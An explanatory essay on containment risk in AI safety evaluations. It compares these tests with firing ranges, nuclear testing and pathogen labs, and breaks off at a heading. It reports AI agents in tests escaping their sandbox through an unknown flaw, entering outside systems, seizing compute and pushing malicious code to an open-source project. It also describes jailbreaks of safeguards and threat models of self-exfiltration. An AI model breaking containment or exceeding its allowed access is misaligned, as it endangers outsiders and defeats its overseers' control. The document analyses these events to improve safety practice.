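# Whether AI systems can be safety-tested without putting the public at risk

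## What is a safety test, and how could it hurt someone outside the lab?

A safety test of an AI model, which specialists usually call an evaluation, is a planned trial to find out what the model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its protections work. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests throughout development. Outside bodies run them too. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation that opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

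Developers test AI systems to inform decisions such as whether to release them. According to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants, testing is meant to show how severe and how likely a harm would be, and the release of systems that cost billions of dollars depends on the results. Many developers have written down in advance how they will act on those results. Under OpenAI's rule, as summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model with "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity needs security controls and safeguards. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Such frameworks commonly call for developers to test a model's capabilities before adding protective measures and to analyse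 the remaining risk afterwards.

Passing a safety test does not certify a model as safe, and UK AISI said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that certification was not its goal. Singapore AISI reports that by mid-2026 several developers could no longer use their tests to rule out a high risk of misuse in biology or cyberattacks.

### The main kinds of test

The simplest test is a set of written questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with doctorates scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, and models exceeded both scores during 2024. The model's answers have no effect outside the test, so this kind of testing is cheap and close to harmless, but it misses a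 lot. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request at first and then comply after a user has reframed it several times. Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests for this reason in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Other tests let the model act as an agent, meaning that it pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. To learn whether an agent could attack a company's network, testers build a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a target, and hide short pieces of text called flags in it for the agent to find. One of UK AISI's ranges has nine flags. Each takes a chain of actions to reach, and together they make up one long attack. Testers repeat the task many times, and each attempt is called a run. They place the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that should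 keep its actions away from outside systems.

Safeguards are the protections around a released model, such as filters against misuse and monitoring of users. To test them, experts pose as attackers and try to get past them. UK AISI did this with two models released six months apart, asking for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known trick to get past the older model's safeguards, but more than seven hours and a new method of attack for the newer model's. By then, the institute had found a way through the safeguards of every system it had tested.

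Trials with human participants measure what a model adds to a person's own ability. UK AISI likens them to randomised controlled trials in medicine. In one study, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Finally, a developer can release a model to a few users and watch what happens before admitting more. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, lists such phased rollouts among the safeguards for its more dangerous models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A limited release can catch behaviour that laboratory tests miss. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made threats against users after its launch, and that people got round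 ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release. But this kind of test takes place among the public, and the people the first users deal with have not agreed to be part of it.

For a summit in November 2023, METR showed UK officials and their guests an early experiment in which an AI agent was told to steal a university student's login details. The student had volunteered and was within the scope of the test, meaning the systems, people and actions that the testers intended to involve. According to UK AISI, the agent researched him and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. If the agent had written to a different student with the same name, that student would have been an outsider, a person or organisation that has not agreed to take part in a test and could be harmed by it.

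### Why testers switch the safeguards off

When a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester does not learn whether it could have written one. That matters because attackers find ways past refusals and filters, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the developer's filters. Testers therefore want to know the most the model could do without these safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it leaves its release safeguards off "to measure what the underlying model can do". UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives the same reason for disabling developers' filters, and a similar one for giving agents access to the open internet, since a capable human attacker would have that too.

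Testers remove more safeguards for some tests than for others. In the tests that Anthropic described, the models ran without misuse filters and monitoring but kept the training that teaches them to behave safely. For some other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which also lack that training. Testers may also make a model more capable, for example by improving its scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools and breaks its task into steps. When UK AISI improved the scaffold of one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

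A test can combine conditions that a developer tries to keep apart in ordinary use: a model at full strength, no filters, an instruction to attack something, and many steps without human intervention. Often the model is also new, and nobody yet knows its limits. Anthropic concedes that testing this way is safe only with adequate containment, meaning all the technical and human measures that keep a test from affecting anything outside it. It adds that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour that reached outsiders.

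Each run of such a test is therefore more hazardous than an ordinary use of the model. Ordinary use may still carry more total risk, because a released model serves a great many people, some of them malicious, while a test involves trained staff and few enough runs that someone can count them and, in principle, watch them.

### From the lab to an outsider

Testing most products before sale protects the buyer, because the main danger begins when customers get them. Cars go through crash tests, toys through checks for choking hazards and medical devices through clinical trials. In its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that merely possessing a powerful AI model, or using it inside the company, could endanger the public, because thieves might take it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals that nobody intended. METR compared this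 with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strict security long before anyone puts the work to use. It added that a developer working in secret puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent. METR still thought testing before release was necessary, but it also wanted earlier tests, closer monitoring inside companies and more disclosure.

A safety test can most directly hurt someone outside the lab when the model acts on real systems. To do that, the model needs a way out of the test, and in 2026 there were several. UK AISI had granted internet access on purpose, Anthropic and its contractor had left a connection open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents broke out through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent needs no hostile aim of its own, since an instruction to find a flag, with no limit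 on where to look, can be enough.

Theft is another route to harm. METR noted that a company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing a model, but the trained model remains worth stealing for as long as the company stores it. Models can also get out by accident, and the Centre for Future Generations cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. Most of this risk comes from building the model and would exist even if nobody tested it. Testing adds two narrower risks. Developers may create dangerous variants to study them, which the Centre likens to gain-of-function research, the practice of giving pathogens new abilities in a laboratory. Test findings are also worth stealing, because a record of which attack defeated a filter, or which protocol worked in the laboratory, would save a criminal much effort. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

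Staff can also abuse their access. METR worried about employees who act for ideological or practical reasons, and testers have access that a malicious customer would struggle to get. For example, UK AISI can switch off developers' cyber filters because it is a trusted partner. If the usual monitoring is also off, the organisation has to watch its own staff in other ways.

Participants in a trial keep whatever they learn, even if they lose access to the model when the trial ends. UK AISI reports that novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies.

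Later events partly supported METR's argument. Models in configurations unavailable to customers did reach people outside the lab, and UK AISI concluded that harm may come from agents in internal research settings as well as from deliberate misuse of public models. The way these incidents happened fits METR's account less well. METR had described agents that might sabotage research, copy themselves off company hardware or recruit human supporters. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI called its models' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that OpenAI's agents also took over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure, which is closer to what METR feared. Still, METR's essay treated testing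 as a remedy and did not name the test as a source of harm. None of these incidents began with a thief or a disloyal employee, so they neither support nor weaken those parts of METR's argument.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses safety engineering's definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that risk also includes how likely the hazard is to become reality and how severe the result would be. A model that can break into networks is the same hazard on an isolated machine as on one connected to the internet, but the risk to people outside the lab is much greater when the machine is connected.

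Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. AI developers mostly use the term for the risk of releasing a model, but it applies equally to testing one. It is easy to misjudge. Anthropic and its contractor believed that the test machines had no internet access, but the machines did, so the test put outsiders at greater risk than either company thought.

The risk of harm also grows with the number of runs. If each run has a probability *p* of harming an outsider and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one harm over *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in 10,000, then 10,000 runs give a probability of about 63%, even though the risk from any single run looks negligible. Real runs are not independent, because one wrong network setting exposes every run that shares it. Harms therefore cluster, and thousands of clean runs in one environment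 provide little evidence about the next. Hardly anyone puts figures like these on AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power.

### Three things the question can mean

Avoiding risk to the public may simply mean avoiding harm to anyone, in which case a test can be judged only by its outcome. In ten runs at UK AISI in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, so by that standard the test went well. In the most serious case, however, this was because a human maintainer of an open-source project spotted malicious code and refused it.

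The question may instead be whether testers can avoid imposing any risk. Testers impose a risk when they expose someone to a chance of harm that the person has not accepted, even if no harm follows. The same test failed this standard because the maintainer had never agreed to be its last safeguard. The standard is so strict that even driving a car past a pedestrian breaches it, since any remaining risk to outsiders counts, however small.

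The question may instead be whether testers can avoid imposing unjustified risk. Besides facts about networks and probabilities, the answer depends on what testers would learn, whether they could learn it from a safer test, what the people exposed stand to gain or lose, and what risk those people would face if the developer released the model untested. The outcome doesn't show whether the risk was justified, since a careless tester may get lucky and a careful one may still cause damage after taking every reasonable precaution. The answer for a single test can therefore be yes in one of these senses and no in another.

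## What makes a firing range safe, and does the same hold for AI tests?

People have tested firearms for centuries and have found ways to do it without shooting bystanders. Whether AI testers can rely on the same methods depends on why those methods work.

### How testers handle guns

The simplest protection is a backstop (a bank of earth or a steel trap) behind the target to catch the bullet. Some bullets miss the backstop or bounce off it, so ranges also keep people out of an exclusion zone beyond it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 403 Volume 2* (2012) sets minimum safety standards for military ranges and contains approved templates for drawing danger areas, along with rules on the signs and fences around them. The American equivalent is the U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025), which absorbed an older Army pamphlet, DA PAM 385-63. It requires warning signs close enough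 together that nobody can walk in without seeing one, and red flags near the entrance, with blinking red lights at night.

Someone must also be able to stop the firing. Every American military firing exercise has a range safety officer, who must be on site and normally has no other duties. Before anyone fires, the officer checks that the danger zone is clear and that the crew has the authorised ammunition. If any unsafe condition arises, the officer must order an immediate cease-fire. Losing communications or control of the beam is reason enough to stop firing a laser, even if nobody has seen anything go wrong.

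A new gun raises a different problem, because nobody yet knows whether the barrel will hold. Proof houses, such as those in London and Birmingham, test this by firing a cartridge loaded to a higher pressure than the gun should meet in normal use. Staff fire the gun remotely from behind a barrier, so a weak barrel bursts inside the enclosure instead of in the owner's hands. If the barrel survives and passes inspection, the proof house stamps it.

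Drop tests show whether a gun will fire when dropped. The tester loads a cartridge case with a live primer, the small cap that ignites the powder, but leaves out the powder and the bullet so that there is little danger if the primer fires. The tester then drops the gun onto a hard surface at several angles and checks whether the primer has fired.

### Working out a danger zone

Range planners call the area a weapon could endanger its surface danger zone. They work out the zone's shape from how far a round can fly, how widely shots spread and how far bullets travel after bouncing.

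For a common 5.56 mm rifle round, the M855, fired over earth at sea level, the planner draws a line from the gun through the target and marks the round's maximum range, 2,958 metres. The planner then widens the line into a wedge, five degrees on either side, to allow for shots that go left or right. A strip along each edge allows for ricochets, which can travel up to 215 metres sideways. Planners expect sideways ricochets as far as 2,450 metres from the gun. At that distance, the wedge extends 2,450 × tan 5°, or about 214 metres, on each side of the line, so the zone is about 860 metres across with the ricochet strips included. The zone also extends 158 metres upward, because a ricochet can rise that high.

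If the shooters stay in fixed positions, the planner may narrow the wedge to two degrees, which reduces the width at that point to about 600 metres. Other conditions make the zone larger. At 7,000 feet, where the air is thinner, the same round can fly 3,668 metres, and each metre per second of tailwind adds another 27 metres. Hard surfaces also widen it, because an ordinary 9 mm pistol bullet can travel 399 metres sideways after hitting steel or concrete, compared with 158 metres after hitting earth or water.

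Changing the ammunition can also make an old calculation useless. A newer round of the same calibre as the M855 flies 3,521 metres at sea level and can ricochet 400 metres sideways. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps therefore require a danger zone for every weapon and the ammunition it uses, and the Army must have one ready before it releases new equipment to its units. A short-range training round can have a smaller zone because it goes no farther than 370 metres at sea level.

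A range without enough land for a danger zone can use barriers instead. On a baffled range, steel plates hang overhead at an angle of 15 degrees and deflect stray bullets towards the ground. If an approved design contains every bullet, fragment and ricochet, the range may need no danger zone outside the baffles. But the barriers work only against ammunition within their limits. The rules forbid armour-piercing and tracer rounds on baffled ranges because these could go through the walls or start a fire. Inspectors also regularly check the steel for dents.

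Partial barriers are not enough on their own. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Small Arms Range Design and Construction* (2010) requires a new range with partial containment to also have enough land for the danger zone of a weapon firing 7.62 mm ammunition.

None of this eliminates the risk. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps aim for a probability of no more than one in 1,000,000 that a munition or dangerous fragment escapes the zone. If that is the chance for each round, a range that fires 100,000 rounds a year has roughly a 10% chance of at least one escape that year, although an escaped round might not hit anyone.

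The figure also leaves out mistakes, because danger zones "should not account for human error". The zones are adequate only if the safety equipment works and trained people follow the procedures. For example, the calculation excludes a soldier who turns round with a loaded rifle, so the neighbours' real risk is higher than the stated one. If a round leaves the zone, the range must stop firing that weapon and munition until someone finds the cause.

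Even a well-run range imposes some risk on people outside it. Its operators accept that risk openly, state it as a number, and have a rule for what to do when a round leaves the range.

### The argument from the firing range

The argument for treating AI tests like gun tests is that testing something dangerous is acceptable if the tester can limit in advance how far its effects can reach and keep outsiders beyond that limit. On this argument, AI testers can do this just as gun testers can, so their tests are acceptable on the same terms.

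The moral principle is plausible, but firing ranges don't quite support it in that form. The bound is probabilistic, as the one-in-a-million figure shows. The military is also responsible for keeping the bullets away from outsiders. When a danger zone extends past the edge of a base, a commander may approve the firing only with good reason to think the bullets will stay on land under military control. The neighbours do not have to stay indoors or stop the bullets themselves. UK AISI's July 2026 test fell short of this standard because an outside maintainer had to stop the malicious code.

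The claim that AI testers can set a bound at all is harder to defend. Gun testers rely on the fact that a bullet has a known maximum range, does not look for a way out, cannot be copied, and is no longer a danger once the firing stops. But ranges also handle weapons for which some of this is not true, so the contrast with AI is weaker than it first appears.

An expert can calculate a bullet's maximum range before anyone fires, because the bullet gets its energy from the powder and loses it to the air. Someone proof-testing a gun barrel does not know whether it will burst, but does know how much powder is in it, and so can choose a strong enough enclosure. An AI tester has no comparable quantity to measure. An agent's reach depends partly on its skill, which may be what the test is meant to find out. Its reach can also grow during the test, for example if the agent finds a password to another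 system.

Repeated trials do not easily fill this gap. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of reaching an outsider, the chance that none does falls to 5% after about 3/*p* runs. A tester would therefore need about three million clean runs to show by trial alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in a million per run. Ten thousand clean runs would support only a claim that the risk is below about three in 10,000. The military derives its danger zones from computer models and laboratory data, and ballistics lets it extrapolate beyond the shots it has observed. AI testers have no comparably reliable theory of what a new model will do.

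A bullet passes through a gap in a wall only by chance, so a small gap may let very few through. An AI agent that is trying to complete a task may find the gap, test it and keep trying until something works. Ranges can handle projectiles that change course. When American crews fire guided air-defence missiles or large rockets, a trajectory safety officer watches the flight and decides whether to destroy the missile or cut its thrust. But a missile's fuel limits how far it can go, and it does not search for gaps as an agent might.

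When several weapons fire in one exercise, planners combine their danger zones on a map. This works because one gun does not extend the range of another. AI agents, however, can help each other. If one finds a way out of the test environment and shares it, the rest can use it. A program that an agent writes can also spread to many machines with almost no effort. A limit that correctly describes how far one agent can cause harm may therefore be too small for a hundred agents.

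Stopping a test does not always end the danger, even on a firing range. Shells that fail to explode stay in the ground, and the Army and Marine Corps treat some target areas as permanently contaminated. They fence or mark these areas and run safety education for people nearby, especially schoolchildren. Still, most of these shells lie where the planners expected them to land. Shutting down an AI agent does not bring back an email it has sent or a program it has uploaded, and the tester may not know who has them.

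In one respect, an AI agent is easier to control than a bullet. A range safety officer cannot stop a bullet once it has been fired, but an agent works in steps, and its commands usually pass through software that the tester controls. In principle, the tester can therefore block a dangerous command before it takes effect, provided that a person or monitoring program recognises the danger in time.

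### Which AI tests are like a firing range?

The answer differs greatly between a written test and an agent on the open internet.

| Fact about a bullet | Model that only answers questions | Agent in a closed network | Agent with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a known maximum reach | Yes, if the answers stay with the testers | Yes, if the isolation works | No |
| It does not look for a way out | Yes, in practice, because it has no tools | No | No, and it is already outside |
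| Nobody can copy it | No, but the test adds little to the risk | No, but copies stay inside if the isolation works | No |
| The danger ends when the test stops | Mostly, though records remain | Yes, if nothing has left the network | No |

A model that only answers questions, with no tools to act on its own, is easier to contain than a gun. The tester needs no exclusion zone as long as nobody runs the code the model writes or publishes its dangerous answers. Testing adds little to the risk that someone steals the model, but the tester has to store the answers securely. The model could also try to mislead the person who reads its answers, but this seems a minor danger with trained readers and a fixed set of questions.

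An agent in a closed network is more like a bullet on a baffled range, but how far the comparison holds depends on the barrier. If no cable or wireless link connects the test machines to anything else, the barrier is physical, and a more skilful agent is little more likely to cross it. But the barrier is often software. The model may also run on different machines from the ones it is attacking, so at least one connection has to cross the barrier.

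Nobody has fully measured the strength of a software barrier, and OpenAI's agents got through one by using a previously unknown flaw. This is like firing an armour-piercing round at a range wall built for ordinary bullets. Range staff can identify such ammunition and ban it beforehand, but an AI tester may not discover that a model is too strong for the barrier until it gets through.

Human error is also a larger part of the problem than you would expect from the danger-zone tables. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test machines were offline, and any estimate of reach that relied on that belief would have been wrong, however careful the rest of the calculation. A tester using a closed network therefore needs evidence that the network is closed, as well as a good design.

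A test that gives an agent open internet access meets none of the conditions. No distance guarantees outsiders' safety, which depends on what the agent does, how quickly the testers notice and how well the outsiders protect themselves. Testers can block most addresses or let the agent read pages without sending anything, which makes the test more like one on a closed network but less realistic. If they leave access open, they cannot justify the test with the firing-range argument and need another reason, such as the value of what they will learn.

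### The best defence of the comparison

A defender of the analogy can accept all these differences and still argue that AI testers have the same duties as people who run a firing range. Before starting, a tester should work out how far the effects could reach, keep outsiders beyond that point, appoint someone who can stop the test and state the risk that remains. A tester who cannot bound the effects can also draw on range practice, where the options are to reduce the charge, strengthen the enclosure or find a larger site.

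Most American range safety rules, including those on danger zones, do not apply to ranges where the military develops and proof-tests weapons. For those ranges, the military must instead write standards that suit the work and protect life and property. It therefore still has a duty to protect people when an unfamiliar weapon requires a different method. AI tests resemble this work more than routine rifle practice because their purpose is to learn about something new.

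Its rules let a senior officer relax the normal firing procedures to make training more realistic, but the extra risk must already fit inside an approved danger zone. The request has to explain why the exception is necessary, describe the hazards and controls, and state the residual risk. Approval lasts at most a year, and any mishap suspends it until an investigation is complete and the officer approves it again. An AI tester who switches off safeguards to make a test more realistic could follow the same principle. The tester may accept more danger inside the approved boundary, but realism does not justify exposing people outside it.

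The firing range analogy is a good guide for many AI tests, which already meet this standard or could easily do so. Written question sets usually meet it, as do trials in which experts try to get past a model's filters and keep the answers to themselves. Other tests can remove the dangerous part, as the drop test does. For instance, an agent that breaks into a dummy server shows much of the skill it would need to break into a real one.

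This defence also rules out any test whose effects nobody can bound in advance, even if testers would learn a great deal from it. UK AISI allowed internet access for the sake of realism, but realism only makes a test more valuable, and under the firing-range argument a test's value cannot offset risk to outsiders. Anyone who uses the argument to defend closed tests must also apply it to open ones.

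AI testers also cannot simply adopt the military's figure of one in a million. A stray rifle bullet will rarely hit more than one or two people, while a program that spreads from machine to machine could damage many organisations at once. Its testers would therefore need a lower probability of escape to match the safety of a rifle range, and they have much less evidence from which to estimate it.

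## What happened to bystanders when other hazardous things were tested?

A firing range protects its neighbours only if planners calculate the danger zone correctly and staff maintain the protections. In other kinds of dangerous work, failures in one or the other have harmed bystanders. In 1954, American scientists misjudged where the fallout from a hydrogen bomb would land. In 2007, a livestock virus escaped from a British site with leaking drains. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona while its factory-fitted emergency braking was off.

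### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. The test, called Castle Bravo, was an experiment with a new solid fuel. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT and remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

Restricted Data (2013), a blog on nuclear history, puts the maximum predicted yield at 6 megatons. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history of the test, reports instead that the bomb's designers told the task force eleven days beforehand that 15 megatons was unlikely but possible. The task force's policy was to protect people against the highest possible yield and equipment against the most likely one. On this account, the islanders were harmed because the fallout forecast was wrong, and a smaller explosion would also have exposed them to fallout.

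The scientists made the forecast by combining the expected shape of the cloud with the winds at each height and the particles' falling speed, about 5,000 feet an hour. They assumed the fallout would come from a column 15 miles wide that ended at the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. They expected any debris that rose higher to stay up until it had spread out and lost most of its radioactivity.

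The Americans' main evidence came from a 10.4-megaton test called Mike, in 1952. They had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship before the test, and they found no contamination on the atoll afterwards. Surveyors could account for only about 5% of Mike's debris, so the rest seemed likely to have gone into the stratosphere.

The scientists knew they had little data and added safety margins. They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of six and widened the danger area by 15 degrees on each side instead of ten. They also included smaller particles than before, which doubled the area. Even with these margins, the forecast showed the inhabited islands outside the danger area.

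The explosion threw up ten million tons of pulverised coral. Much of it was too heavy to stay in the stratosphere and fell from the head of the mushroom cloud, which was 66 to 100 miles wide by different estimates. The line of heaviest expected fallout passed 45 miles from Rongelap, an inhabited atoll. That would have been far enough if the debris had come from a column 15 miles wide, but it was too close for a cloud this wide. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the atoll's uninhabited northern islands, 110 miles from the explosion.

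The scientists had added margins for longer fallout times and smaller particles, but these could not make up for leaving out the largest source of debris. In July 1953, one of the scientists, Harold Plank, had reported possible fallout from the top of Mike's cloud, but the planners thought such particles would take more than 12 hours to land and would no longer be dangerous by then. When Kunkle and Ristvet redrew the danger area to account for the cloud's extra width, it covered both Rongelap and neighbouring Rongerik.

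Other accounts put more blame on the wind or the commanders. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission told the press that the wind had shifted. The Nuclear Museum writes that the commanders went ahead despite an increased risk of fallout on inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the important high-level winds were within about ten degrees of the forecast, and that lower winds carried the lower debris back to Bikini. The two men worked for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and for a US defence agency, so their defence of the commanders deserves some caution. Their explanation of the fallout is stronger, because photographs of the cloud and a sea survey after a similar test that May support it. Even so, they record that planners discussed Rongelap by name at the midnight briefing, where the most pessimistic plot showed some debris heading towards it. The planners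 decided the debris would travel too slowly to arrive.

The official Danger Area, about 335 miles by 150, offered the islanders little protection. It existed mainly to keep foreign observers away from the tests, and the Americans had drawn its eastern edge so that Rongelap's people could still fish and gather breadfruit on a nearby atoll. For fallout, the task force used a separate wedge that extended 500 miles downwind, which crews searched for ships and aircraft. Under the rules, the wedge could not include inhabited islands, but this safeguard depended on the same mistaken forecast.

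The Bravo nuclear test exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. Surveys suggest that someone who stayed on Rongelap would have received about 180 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure), compared with 22 on Utirik, more than 300 miles from the explosion. Two days after the test, Rongelap was being evacuated and people on Utirik were still waiting to leave. The fallout also reached the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and the chief radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

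The task force knew of ways to reduce the fallout. It tested four of the six bombs in the series on barges, partly because an explosion over deep water throws up less coral. An explosion high in the air would have reduced the fallout much further, but the scientists could not have placed the bomb accurately enough for their instruments, and they doubted that any aircraft could safely carry it. They set Bravo off on a reef because it was the most heavily instrumented test of the series and the instruments needed solid ground. In effect, they accepted more fallout in return for better measurements, much as an AI tester accepts more risk by allowing internet access for realism.

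Bravo most resembles an AI test in which the testers are wrong about how the model could affect the outside world. Anthropic made this kind of error when it mistakenly believed its test machines were offline. Strict limits on a run's length or on the tools an agent may use may achieve little if the agent has a route out that nobody considered. Earlier tests without any known harm also don't prove that the testers understand the hazard correctly, as the scientists at Bikini learned after Mike.

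### Pirbright

Laboratories choose their containment according to the microbes they handle, usually on a scale of four biosafety levels (BSL). BSL-1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and BSL-2 is for those that pose a moderate danger. BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, and it requires measures such as controlled airflow. BSL-4 is for the deadliest microbes, usually those without a good treatment or vaccine, and staff wear sealed suits or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

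*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in about 2010 and 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in the United States in 2008. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases of the most tightly regulated microbes and toxins. Eleven of these involved an infected worker, and none of the infections killed anyone or spread to another person.

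Britain has a separate scale for animal diseases. It puts foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep, in the strictest category. In August 2007, the disease appeared on a farm in Surrey, near a site at Pirbright that two establishments shared. The Institute for Animal Health used small amounts of the virus for research, while the company Merial grew it in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine.

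The *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) found very little doubt that the outbreak virus came from the site. The strain was not thought to be circulating in nature, but Merial and the institute had both been using it. Genetic analysis could not settle which of them was responsible, because the outbreak virus differed from Merial's at five positions and from the institute's at six.

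Both establishments had good protections inside their laboratories. Air flowed inwards, filters cleaned it on the way out, and workers had to shower before leaving and then keep away from farms. Inspectors found no fault in the air systems that could explain the outbreak.

The drains were much worse. Each establishment disinfected its liquid waste with chemicals before sending it to a shared treatment plant, which used caustic soda to kill any virus that remained. Merial produced so much virus that some probably survived the first treatment. The pipes to the plant therefore had to be leakproof, but they were old and almost certainly leaking. The institute, Merial and the government's farming department, Defra, had discussed replacing the pipes for years without finding the money.

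Spratt thought the most likely explanation was that virus had leaked from the pipes into the soil and that contractors' vehicles had carried it to the farm. He stressed that this was unproven, because nobody had shown by experiment that live virus had escaped.

Merial's site director accepted that live virus was probably in the company's waste, but the institute's safety officer apparently did not know this. The director was also Merial's lead safety officer, so he had to weigh safety against production. Defra licensed and inspected the site while also paying for about 65% of the institute's work there. A later review, quoted in the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report*, concluded that Defra could not act as an independent regulator of such laboratories.

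The UK government counted eight infected premises in the foot and mouth outbreak and acknowledged effects across Great Britain. Iain Anderson, who led another review, called it "an avoidable event that should never have happened", according to Farmers Weekly's *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak*. Christian Today's *Report says foot and mouth blamed on 'shabby' lab* notes a second accidental leak that November.

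Pirbright resembles an AI test that a developer and a contractor run together, where each may look after its own systems well while neither checks the connection between them. It also shows why testers should treat everything containment depends on as part of the containment, including routine parts that people are reluctant to fund.

### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

An escape of a human virus could do far more damage. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in September 2011 that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. H5N1 often kills the people it infects but does not spread easily between them. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached a similar result by a different method. An American advisory board recommended against publishing their papers, and a moratorium on such research followed.

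Supporters of these experiments hoped to learn how a natural strain might start to spread among people, while critics feared that an accident could start the pandemic the work was meant to help prevent. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby tried to quantify that risk. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell's summary of their estimate.

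They began with records of infections among workers in BSL-3 laboratories. An infected worker starts a pandemic only if the virus then spreads out of control, so the chance of a pandemic is smaller than the chance of an infection. For one laboratory working for one year, they put the chance of a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1%. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths per laboratory-year:

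| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | If it kills 2 million | If it kills 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200 | 140,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,400,000 |

Rozell gives a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, but the 2,000 combines the higher probability with the lower death toll. Combining the two lower estimates gives 200. These figures are averages over many laboratory-years, in almost all of which nobody would die. A second calculation, based on infections at an American research institute, gave 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths for each year that one person worked on such viruses.

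Fouchier started from the same data but argued that, with his laboratory's special precautions, an accident there would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. That annual risk is between 3.3 million and 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. Even if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby disagree with Fouchier mainly about how far precautions reduce the risk. They judged the work by the record of BSL-3 laboratories in general. Fouchier could fairly object that an average overstates the danger in an unusually careful laboratory. But nobody can check a rate of one in 33 billion years by watching laboratories, so his figure depends almost entirely on how much protection he assumes each precaution gives.

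Such calculations can easily be too optimistic. If a laboratory has three barriers that each fail independently once in 1,000 attempts, all three will fail together only once in a billion attempts. But a shortage of money or a careless manager can weaken all of them at once. At Pirbright, the chemical treatment was probably incomplete and the pipes behind it were also leaking. This is a good reason to distrust Fouchier's figure, though it doesn't prove Lipsitch and Inglesby right.

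The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Because this estimate covers the whole country, it suggests a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but still a far higher one than Fouchier's.

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics. They read it as requiring that any experiment that endangers human life offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that safer methods could not provide. A critic can therefore accept a low estimate of the risk and still object if a safer experiment would produce the same knowledge.

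AI testers face the same problem as Fouchier when they combine a sandbox, a monitoring program and a human supervisor. If they multiply the three failure rates to estimate the chance that all three protections fail, they need evidence that one mistake could not disable more than one of them.

### The Tempe crash

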